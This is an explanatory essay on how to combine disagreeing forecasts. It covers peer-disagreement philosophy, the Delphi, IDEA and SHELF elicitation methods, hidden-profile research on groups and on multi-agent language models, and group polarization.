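Philosophers have a related debate about *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and equally good judgment. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43, while another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. It seems that neither should be more confident in their own answer than in the other's.

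The *equal weight view* says that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Elga (2006) defends it in *Reflection and Disagreement* by showing that favoring your own opinion leads to an absurd result. Suppose that whenever you and a peer disagree, you think there is a 60% chance that you are the one who is right. After 100 disagreements, you will expect to have been right about 60 times and your peer about 40 times. You could then conclude that you have better judgment than your peer without checking a single answer.

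On the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. This seems to require us to give up nearly all our convictions, because intelligent, well-informed people disagree about almost every interesting question. Elga replies that we don't regard most of our opponents as peers on these questions. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so each already thinks the other has poor judgment in this area.

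This makes the equal weight view easier to accept but much less useful. Two forecasters who disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI may also disagree about how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. If each therefore decides that the other isn't a peer, the equal weight view won't require either of them to change their forecast.

The view also has a problem when a peer rejects the view itself, because following it then seems to require becoming less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that the view's advice is incoherent if it applies to every question, and suggests moving toward a peer's opinion on many questions but not on how to handle disagreement.

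Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, makes a different objection, that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports 30%. One person says 30%, and a peer misjudges the evidence and says 70%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, which gives the mistake as much weight as the correct answer. On Kelly's alternative, the *total evidence view*, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. The person who said 30% may have some reason to move up, but the one who said 70% should move further.

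The best objection to this is that neither person can tell which of them made the mistake. Each thinks they judged the evidence correctly, so each will think the other should move further. A defender of Kelly's view can reply that this is a problem with people, not with the standard. Someone who has made a mistake in a proof may feel as certain as someone who hasn't, but only the person with the correct proof has a good reason to believe the theorem.

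Kelly also questions whether one of the two has to be wrong. If one person is at 70% and a peer is slightly lower, and both accept that either answer is a reasonable response to the evidence, it is hard to see why either should have to change their mind. A defender of equal weight can reply that a given body of evidence supports only one rational probability, which philosophers call the *uniqueness thesis*. In Bayesian terms, this means that there is only one rational prior, so the philosophers face the same question as Morris and Hanson.

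### Is it right to average after a discussion?

The equal weight view seems to support averaging. In Kelly's example, an agnostic puts the probability that God exists at 0.5 and an atheist puts it at 0.1. If they are peers, then under the equal weight view both should move to 0.3. The argument for averaging is stronger after a discussion than before one. Before people talk, their forecasts may differ because of private evidence, and averaging would weaken the effect of that evidence. Once they have shared it, more of the remaining difference should come from errors of judgment, which can cancel out when the forecasts are averaged.

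But equal weight doesn't always mean taking the average. One of the friends at the restaurant probably made an arithmetic mistake, so they should consider $43 and $45 equally likely and check the bill again, rather than conclude that they each owe $44. The right formula for combining probabilities also depends on whether one peer or both misjudged the evidence.

Averaging with one peer at a time can also give results that depend on the order of the meetings. Someone at 10% who meets a peer at 30% and then one at 80% goes to 20% and then to 50%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends up at 37.5%. The average of all three original forecasts is 40%. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* finds that several obvious ways of making the equal weight view precise in Bayesian terms don't work.

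The total evidence view doesn't support any fixed formula, because the right answer depends on who judged the evidence better. An organizer who can follow the arguments should give more weight to forecasts backed by better ones, but averaging the final forecasts may still be the best option for an organizer who can't.

In the safety test example, the average of Alice's 60% and Bob's 25% is 42.5%. But if either of them is right about how the test works, the correct answer is 60% or 25%. An organizer who had only their numbers would have to pick a number in between, while one who had heard their reasons would know to try the test on some unsafe systems.

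## The Delphi method and its descendants

The Delphi method lets forecasters exchange numbers and reasons without meeting. It originated in the late 1940s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe an early test in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They used a series of questionnaires instead of a conversation to seek the most reliable consensus a group of experts could offer.

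### How a Delphi panel works

In the Delphi method, an organizer sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately. The organizer then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually containing the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. Everyone may then revise. The organizer asks people whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them, passes their reasons on to the others for criticism, and collects new answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. After the last one, the organizer reports a statistic such as the median as the group's answer.

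Each step is meant to prevent something that often goes wrong in meetings:

| Step | Problem in meetings |
|---|---|
| Private first answers | The first person to speak influences everyone else's starting point |
| Anonymity | People defer to rank or reputation, and don't like to back down in public |
| Feedback through the organizer | A few people do most of the talking, and the conversation drifts |
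| Several rounds | People have to answer before they have had time to check anything |
| A statistical summary | The group feels it must agree, and minority views disappear |

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that in most of RAND's experiments, answers that were far apart in the first round moved closer together in later rounds. The feedback the organizer sends participants between rounds partly determines whether their answers also move closer to the truth.

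### Sending back numbers or reasons

Suppose five engineers estimate the probability that a new bridge will open by the end of the year. They say 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%. The median is 20%, and the interquartile range is 15% to 25%.

The 60% comes from Ruth. She would have said 20% too, but the contractor told her that the last section is already in place. She thinks this news is six times as likely if the bridge will open on time as if it won't, so she multiplied her odds of 1/4 by 6 and got 3/2, or 60%.

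If the organizer sends back only the median, the other four have little reason to change their forecasts. They can't tell that somebody said 60%, because the median would still be 20% if Ruth had said 21%. But Ruth can see that she is far from the median. Suppose she gives in and drops to 40%. The median stays at 20% and the mean falls from 26% to 22%, so the panel agrees more closely but has lost some of its best evidence.

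If the organizer also sends back Ruth's reason, and the others hadn't heard it before and believe it, each of them can multiply their odds by 6. This raises their forecasts to 40%, 51%, 60% and 67%, and the median to 60%.

But Ruth might instead have said 60% because she misread the deadline as the end of next year. If she saw only the median, she would probably make the same move to 40%, which this time is an improvement but still too high. If the forecasters exchanged reasons, somebody would point out the mistake and she could go straight to 20%. The median alone shows Ruth that her answer is unusual, but not whether she knows more than the others or has misunderstood the question.

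The interquartile rule requires only Ruth and the engineer at 10% to explain their estimates. If the three panelists in the middle all rely on the same outdated construction schedule, the panel may never find out.

Whether exchanging reasons appears to help depends on whether researchers measured agreement or accuracy. According to Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Dalkey found in 1969 that medians alone produced consensus as effectively as medians with arguments. We would expect this if people like Ruth move toward the middle whether or not they should. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues draw a different lesson about accuracy from later research. Answers can converge without improving, and it increasingly looks as if improvement requires feedback that includes reasons.

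### Delphi against averages and meetings

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experimental evidence in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi did better than mechanical averaging, which they call "statistical groups", in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

If Delphi had no real advantage and each result were a coin flip, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. It would win at least five of six about 11% of the time, so its record against discussion groups could easily be luck. Both counts ignore the size of the differences and leave out unpublished studies.

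Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group procedures. They also warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original in important ways, which makes it hard to generalize about "Delphi." RAND designed the method for experts on difficult practical questions, but Dalkey's 1969 experiments used questions whose answers can be found in an almanac. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, an editorial published with Rowe and Wright's review, adds that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

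Early comparisons of Delphi with meetings show how much those conditions matter. Dalkey found that anonymous exchange was slightly more accurate than face-to-face discussion, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a 1970 study by Farquhar, the face-to-face group did substantially better on a complex software estimate. In a 1966 dissertation that supporters of Delphi often cited, Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups were clearly more accurate.

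Sackman calls Campbell's comparison a straw man. The discussion groups had no leader, had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, and had to state their estimates openly. Campbell also didn't check whether either kind of group could beat a straight-line extension of the recent trend.

### Consensus or conformity?

Sackman worked at RAND, which had developed Delphi and published his attack on it. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated, and that governments and companies should drop it until someone had established it experimentally. He admitted that he had examined only about 150 of several hundred Delphi studies, and described his verdict on the results of most of them as suggested rather than proven.

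Sackman's most serious charge is that the consensus Delphi produces is really conformity. Panelists know that the organizer will probably report the median as the best estimate, so once they have seen it, it looks like the correct answer. Anyone who holds out also risks having to go through the same questions again. Sackman thinks real consensus comes from people arguing and learning from each other, not from panelists changing their estimates because of a statistic.

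He compares Delphi with a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People sat in a completely dark room and judged how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed, but it seemed to drift because they had nothing to compare its position with. People who first judged alone gave different answers, but when they then heard each other's answers in groups of two or three, their answers converged within three sessions. Delphi panels usually take a similar number of rounds to converge, three or four.

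People are more likely to conform to the median when they haven't thought much about their own forecasts, because they have little reason to defend them. Sackman timed himself on a Bell Canada questionnaire and got through 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each.

The comparison with Sherif is limited, though. Unlike his participants, who had no evidence to share because the light wasn't moving, Delphi panelists may have some. Researchers can also check whether the panelists' answers get closer to the truth.

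Simple conformity also can't make a median more accurate. People who move toward the median without crossing it leave it exactly where it was, as Ruth did when she dropped to 40%. For the median to change, somebody has to cross it, and that takes a new reason or second thoughts. So if panelists did nothing but conform, Delphi shouldn't have beaten simple pooling as often as it did in Rowe and Wright's review. (A mean is easier to shift, since it changes whenever people on one side give way more than people on the other.)

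But conformity can make the individual panelists look more accurate. Suppose the three forecasters from earlier, who gave 10%, 30% and 80% to an event that then happened, had all switched to their mean of 40%. Their average squared error would have fallen by 19%, from 0.447 to 0.36, but the group's mean forecast would still have been 40%. A study of Delphi therefore has to show that the group's combined answer improved, but many studies report mainly on the individuals.

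Organizers can also avoid some of the problem by no longer asking for consensus. Sackman asked whether they should publish the first-round answers with their full spread. For a forecast like the "one-in-five chance" of an AI disaster from MIT's Delphi survey, this would show readers how far the experts had moved and how much they still disagreed.

### IDEA: discuss, then answer alone

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a version of Delphi that doesn't seek consensus. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

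**Investigate.** Each person researches the question and answers privately. For a probability, they give the lowest and highest plausible figures, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with one tend to anchor on it and give too narrow a range. For a quantity, they also say how confident they are that their range contains the truth, and an analyst rescales everyone's range to the same confidence level. For example, if someone's best guess is 10 and they are 60% sure that the answer is between 6 and 18, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60 to get an 80% range of roughly 4.7 to 20.7.

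**Discuss.** Everyone sees the group's answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure very high or very low, and people compare evidence and clarify what the question means. They can talk directly, by email, online or in person, so they are less anonymous than in Delphi.

**Estimate.** Everyone answers again, privately. Nobody has to defend the new answer or match it to anyone else's.

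**Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers, usually with an arithmetic mean.

In the guide's example, a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow at a reef. The mean of the first answers was 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. All but one of the first answers were 0.5 or lower, so using the median instead of the mean would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

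That group was part of a larger test on the Great Barrier Reef. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them 14 questions about things like water temperature and coral bleaching. Researchers could later check 13 of the answers. Eighteen people left after the first round. The error scores for the other 58 can be compared with those of their groups' averages (lower is better):

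| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group average | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Both individuals and group averages became more accurate after discussion, so the improvement did not come only from individuals conforming. But averaging helped more than discussion did. The typical group average before discussion was more accurate than the typical individual after it.

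The improvement was also less consistent for groups than for individuals. Of the 44 people who changed any best guess, 36 became more accurate overall, and the typical person improved on 67% of the answers they changed. For group averages, the figure was 52%. Six of the eight groups still became more accurate overall, because their improvements were larger than their losses. The groups' ranges were supposed to contain the truth 80% of the time, and the typical group improved from 69% to 77%.

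Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of conformity. If anything, participants were too attached to their first answers, and typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses. Many of the useful changes corrected mistakes that came from confusion about the question. One participant withdrew a starfish estimate of 60 as an error and replaced it with 0.6. Another had been wrong about which town the reef was near. A panel that has argued about AI risk for months probably has fewer such mistakes left to correct.

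### What improves between rounds

IDEA's developers also tested it on political forecasts, in a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2011. In *The Intelligence Game*, Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues (2012) report that in the first year, people who revised their forecasts were 23% more accurate on their second answers than on their first. They conclude that discussion improves group averages, but the 23% figure is for individual forecasts that were revised. Individual forecasts can improve without discussion, as when the three forecasters above became 19% more accurate just by adopting their own mean.

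The same paper compares IDEA groups with a plain average of other analysts' forecasts. The American groups beat that average by 10% and the Australian groups by 51%. But the Australians answered different questions, which the researchers had matched to the official ones as closely as they could. Because the average also came from different people, the comparison can't isolate the effect of discussion.

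Hanea and colleagues analyzed all four years of the tournament, with 150 participants and 155 questions. Most people who changed their minds moved toward what happened. On the project's website, people who wrote more comments and added or viewed more sources had better scores. This fits the idea that exchanging evidence helps, but conscientious people may both comment more and forecast better.

People also became more confident after the discussion phase, giving narrower ranges. Unlike accuracy, this increase in confidence was not significantly related to how active they had been. The researchers suspect that it came from seeing other people's ranges and not from the discussion. If so, numbers and reasons had different effects, and seeing the numbers made people surer without necessarily making them better informed.

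Neither the reef study nor the tournament analysis had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question again.

It also matters who changes their answer. The usual hope is that people who know the subject will hold firm while people who were guessing give way, which would pull the mean toward the better-informed side. This requires better-informed people to be more confident. In the tournament, people with narrower ranges were not significantly more accurate. On the reef questions, Hemming and colleagues found no correlation between people's initial accuracy and how much they changed their answers. Both datasets therefore give little support to the hope. If IDEA improves forecasts, it probably does so in some other way, such as by correcting misunderstandings.

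### Predicting which studies will replicate

The repliCATS project used IDEA on a much larger scale. Its participants judged whether published findings in the social and behavioral sciences would replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeated the study would get the same result. *Introducing {aggreCAT}* (Wilkinson and Gould, 2026) reports that they assessed 4,000 claims. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that, as in other IDEA studies, group members did not have to agree on a joint answer.

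In a pilot, 25 people assessed 25 papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The mean of their final answers was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the papers (84%). Its Brier score was 0.152, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But some of the replication attempts were famous, and Wilkinson and Gould say that many participants probably knew the results. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that IDEA groups can predict replications they haven't heard about.

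Wilkinson and Gould use the pilot data to compare ways of combining the answers, as a small test of whether written reasons can improve an average. Giving more weight to people who listed more distinct reasons produced a Brier score of 0.154, which was no better than the plain mean. Weighting people by the width of their ranges produced 0.137. With only 25 papers, these differences may not mean much. But it isn't surprising that counting reasons didn't help, since Ruth had only one reason.

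Organizers also use IDEA where no outcome is available. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025), 33 participants from eight countries proposed and scored issues concerning AI, national security and human enhancement, then discussed them and scored them again anonymously. The process can identify issues that well-informed people consider important, but there are no correct scores for checking their judgments.

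### SHELF: agreeing on what an observer would think

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings back both the experts' meeting and the goal of consensus. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it to turn experts' knowledge about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is.

Before the meeting, the organizers put the relevant evidence into a dossier so that everyone works from the same material. At the meeting, each expert first makes private judgments. If the question is how many months the bridge will take to finish, an engineer might write down a plausible range of 3 to 24 months, then a median of 9, meaning she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. She then divides each half into two equally likely parts, perhaps at 7 and 13 months. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's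 numbers, shows the curves to the group and asks the experts to explain the differences.

The group then has to agree on one distribution for the rational impartial observer, who is imagined to have heard the whole discussion, even if the experts never agree with each other. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's numbers and points out what it implies, such as a 10% chance that the work takes more than 18 months. If that looks wrong, the group adjusts the distribution.

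The observer lets people compromise without pretending to have changed their minds. In the earlier example about the opening date, Ruth might still believe 60% but accept that an observer who had heard some colleagues' doubts about the contractor would say 45%. The group can also give a good argument more weight than a bad one, whereas IDEA's average weights everyone's forecast equally, even if they ignored the discussion.

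However, the experts make the final judgment together and in the open, so the problems that Delphi tried to avoid can return at that stage. A senior engineer can dominate a discussion of what the observer would think as easily as a discussion of the bridge. Hanea and colleagues object to consensus methods partly for this reason and partly because nobody can verify or reproduce the result. Anyone can recompute an average from the experts' final answers, but another meeting of the same experts might produce a different consensus.

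The imaginary observer also helps less when the experts disagree about what is reasonable. Suppose the AI skeptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20% each think the other has misjudged evidence that both have seen. Each group may then expect a rational observer to agree with it. They could agree to imagine an observer who is unsure which group to trust, but they would then have to decide how much weight the observer gives each group and whether to average probabilities or odds.

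## Why groups overlook facts that only one member holds

Exchanging reasons helps only if people mention evidence that the others lack. Psychologists use *hidden profiles* to test whether groups do this. In these problems, the right answer becomes clear only when members pool facts that each of them holds alone.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person sees two facts against the suspect and one in favor, and so leans toward guilty. Together, though, they have two facts against and three in favor.

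Suppose three people share two facts that point to guilt, and each also holds one fact that points to innocence. The prior is 50%, and each fact independently doubles or halves the odds of guilt. Each person's odds are 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, or a 67% probability. Pooling all five facts gives odds of 2 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, or 33%. Averaging the forecasts leaves the group at 67%, and extremizing moves it further from 33%. Delphi's rule that outliers must explain themselves doesn't help either, because all three people give the same number.

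### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts, which other students had rated beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had the most positive facts. In some groups everyone read everything. In others, the researchers divided up A's strengths and the other candidates' weaknesses:

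| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each member read | 2 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |
| What the four members had together | 8 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 4 negative |

The researchers told participants that others might have different information. They also collected the sheets before the discussion, so people had to talk from memory.

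When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose A. When the facts were divided as in the table, 24% chose A and 71% chose B. Discussion didn't correct members' first impressions in these groups. Before it, 25% of members preferred A and 61% preferred B, and afterward 20% preferred A and 75% preferred B.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, so in a third set of groups they gave two members facts that favored B and two members facts that favored C. Only 12% of these groups chose A. Across all the groups with divided facts, only seven chose A, and each of those seven included at least two people who already preferred A. A vote before discussion would have produced much the same decisions.

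Students may reasonably disagree about what makes a good president, and even among those who had read everything, a third preferred someone other than A before the discussion. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes therefore repeated the experiment with a rating for each characteristic and money for choosing the best candidate. People's preferences became much more uniform, but the groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

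The psychologists Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to make the best choice than groups whose members all had full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. If this figure is an odds ratio, as is usual when meta-analyses compare success rates, one-third of groups with a hidden profile would solve a problem that 80% of fully informed groups solve.

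### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus tested what people remembered before and after the discussion, rather than counting how often they mentioned each fact. In groups whose facts were divided among members, people remembered more of the winner's strengths afterward, most of which everyone had already read, but not significantly more of the winner's weaknesses, most of which only some members had read.

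Later researchers measured the discussions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 23 hidden-profile studies and found a correlation of 0.69 between whether information was shared and how much discussion time it got. The correlation would have been about zero if groups had spent equal time on shared and unshared information. The extra time on shared facts seems to do little good. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

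Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If each member independently recalls and mentions a fact with probability p, a fact held by n members comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Groups can overlook a fact that only one member holds even when nobody is lazy or secretive. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time.

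In the student election, suppose a member scores each candidate by subtracting negative facts from positive ones. A scores −2 and B scores +3 on the member's own sheet. The other three members hold six more of A's strengths and three more of B's weaknesses. If they mention 30% of these facts, A rises on average to −0.2 and B falls to 2.1. Even a member who forgets nothing and weighs every fact fairly will usually prefer B. For A to overtake B on average, members would have to mention more than 56% of their private facts.

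Getting people to say more about everything may be enough to bring out private facts. By the formula, when p = 0.9, a private fact comes up 90% of the time and a shared one almost always. This fits the results in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's *Process gains in group decision making*. Their groups did better than the average of their members' earlier decisions, but worse than they could have done with a full exchange of information. The paper attributes this shortfall to too little exchange overall, not to a bias toward shared facts.

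Adding people who know the same shared facts is less useful because it doesn't make private facts more likely to come up. If each of eight members has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know comes up 94% of the time, while a fact only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time.

The chance that someone mentions a fact also depends on what they already believe. Stasser and Titus argue that people more easily recall facts that support their current preference, and that people in a debate feel expected to argue for their side. A student who prefers B is therefore especially unlikely to mention A's strengths, which are the facts the group needs.

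People may also keep quiet deliberately. Sunstein, a legal scholar, says they may do so because what others say convinces them that their own information is wrong, or because they fear disapproval.

### Hearing the facts may not be enough

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates, then had them read a record of a discussion in which every fact had come out, instead of holding a discussion themselves. The participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. People who have already formed a preference seem to judge new facts by whether they fit it.

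So the sampling formula can't be the full explanation. Winquist and Larson's result suggests that groups benefit when members share private facts, but those facts then have to overcome the impressions members formed without them.

Private facts are also harder to believe. In the bridge example from the last section, only Ruth has heard from the contractor, so no one can back her up. Anyone who has read the construction schedule can confirm what it says. Giving a confirmed fact some extra credit is reasonable, since Ruth may have misheard. But five people who confirm the same schedule still have only one source. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people failing to correct for such repetition. In a group of four with p = 0.3, each shared fact is mentioned by an average of 1.2 people, and each private fact by 0.3.

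### What helps

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups share more information when someone structures the discussion, for example by telling members to go through all the evidence before deciding or by making sure everyone speaks (a correlation of 0.41). Cooperation correlated more strongly with sharing (0.57), but studies usually measured it by asking members how cooperative the discussion had been, and members may have called it cooperative because others shared a lot.

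Groups also seem to search harder when they think there is an answer to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups of students a murder mystery. They led some groups to believe they had enough evidence to solve it and others to believe they didn't. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch cite this study as evidence that people process information more deeply when a task has a demonstrably correct answer.

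Other remedies target individual members. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which draws on a 2004 review, recommends asking members before the meeting to recall what they know, and telling them about each other's expertise. If everyone knows that only Ruth is in touch with the contractor, they know what to ask her and have more reason to believe her answer.

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. A devil's advocate may help less when the shared facts are more misleading.

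Asking people to withhold their opinions at first should reduce early advocacy, but it doesn't stop them from forming opinions. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, people's private preferences were enough to cause the failure. Having people exchange facts before they settle on an answer may work better, but this conflicts with Delphi and IDEA, which both ask for private answers first. An organizer could compromise by collecting everyone's evidence along with their first forecast.

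Tausczik and Huang tested online discussions with 4 to 32 people and found that larger groups tended to share more facts, but people in medium-sized groups performed best.

### Language models with hidden profiles

Groups of language models have the same problem. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from human studies and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share.

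In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts favor two towns, one across a bridge and one through a tunnel. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. Between them, the other two know that a truck was heading for the tunnel and that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is a third place, North Hill, but the agents must combine these facts to see that the bridge and tunnel are unsafe.

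Across 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. On the three tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado wrote, people's accuracy rose from 12.5% to 38.5% after discussion, but people who had all the facts reached 60.4%.

Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised their accuracy on those three tasks only from about 20% to 47%. The researchers then tried stronger measures on 18 tasks:

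| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two-stage discussion | 80% | 73% |
| Forced disclosure of every fact | 93% | 98% |

In the two-stage discussion, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarize the best evidence and vote.

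Gemini got 55% with ordinary discussion on the full benchmark, so its 17% here looks strangely low, and the improvements in its column may be exaggerated. But forced disclosure worked so well for both models that their main problem must be failing to mention facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants, by contrast, saw all the facts and still chose wrongly.

These models are more than a year old, but newer ones still have trouble. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on HiddenBench in August. One of them, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, scored 43% when agents simply took turns and 95% when each had all the facts. Their remedy is a program that directs the conversation. After every message, each agent rates how likely each answer is. The program uses these ratings and the transcript to decide whether to challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, or ask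 a quiet agent for new facts.

Agents averaged 83% accuracy with the best version of this program, compared with 26% when they took turns. DeepSeek-v4-Pro got every task right. The 83% average was also 13 points higher than the average for agents who had all the facts but couldn't discuss them, perhaps because weaker models handle a few facts at a time better than a long list.

A human facilitator couldn't copy the whole method. Before the program commits to a move, it tries every available one, lets the agents respond to each, and compares the results. A facilitator can't rewind a meeting to do this. The agents can also infer from the program's requests that unshared facts exist, which they weren't told in the ordinary discussions. But a facilitator could easily ask a quiet member for their most useful facts. When Babu and colleagues removed this option from the program, accuracy fell more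 than when they removed any other.

### Are expert forecasts like this?

Hidden profiles are a worst case by design, because the private facts all favor one option while the shared facts favor another. Stasser and Titus also describe a group with seven facts in favor of A and four in favor of B, where each member knows three of the facts for A and two of the facts for B. All the members prefer A before the discussion, so the group gets the right answer even if the discussion is useless. The experiments show that groups usually fail when the shared evidence is misleading, but not how often real panels have misleading shared evidence.

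Forecasters also have some advantages over the students. They can keep their notes, look things up and write to each other for weeks, all of which should raise p. They give probabilities instead of choosing one option, so a partial exchange can still help. If one of the three people judging the suspect hears one more exonerating fact, that person's estimate falls from 67% to 50%, whereas a vote might not change.

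In other ways forecasting is probably harder. Nobody can demonstrate the right probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams focused more on shared information in tasks without a demonstrable answer (a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.62), though only four studies contributed to the higher figure. They also found that teams share less when their members are less alike, and when fewer of them could have found the answer alone. An organizer who invites machine-learning researchers, economists and generalists to get a wider range of evidence may therefore have to work harder to get them to share it.

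The laboratory facts are also unusually simple. Everyone can accept that they are true, and most people agree on which candidate each one favors. Forecasters of AI risk may disagree about what a fact means, as Alice and Bob did when the AI system passed its safety test. Some may also know things they can't share. An AI company employee bound by a confidentiality agreement won't reveal an unreleased model's test results, even in a well-run discussion.

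## Group polarization, groupthink and social influence

Even when people share their evidence, discussion can push a group's opinion too far, silence members who have doubts, or make answers more alike without making them more accurate. These problems have different causes, though people often call them all "groupthink". *Group polarization* is a shift after discussion toward a more extreme version of what the group already thought. *Groupthink*, as the psychologist Irving Janis described it in 1972, is the suppression of doubts in a close-knit group. Social influence can also work without discussion, when people only see each other's estimates.

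### Moving further in the same direction

In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students for their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans. The students answered privately, discussed the questions in small groups until they agreed, and answered privately again. After the discussion, their fairly good opinion of de Gaulle had improved and their fairly poor opinion of Americans had worsened. If the students had simply compromised, their average opinion would have stayed about the same.

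Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, found the same pattern among 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

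Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme after deliberation, so people weren't just saying what the group wanted to hear. Opinions within each side also became more alike. Sunstein (2009) thinks the same process helps terrorist networks move otherwise ordinary people to violence. Once a group has cut itself off, its members can dismiss whatever outsiders say, so nothing interrupts the process.

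A group's average can also become more extreme because a dissenter gives in to the majority. Suppose four people say 80% and one says 20%, for a mean of 68%. If the fifth person switches to 80%, the mean rises to 80%, although nobody has gone beyond what most of the group already thought. To show that discussion makes people more extreme, researchers have to look at individual answers as well as the mean.

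### Arguments or comparison?

Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. The first is that people in a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side. Each member has heard only some of them, so in a discussion everyone hears new reasons to believe what they already believed.

The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the group. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe may think of herself as unusually worried. When she learns that everyone else on the panel also says 10%, she no longer looks unusually worried, so she moves to 15%. Others do the same, and the panel's average rises although nobody has offered any evidence.

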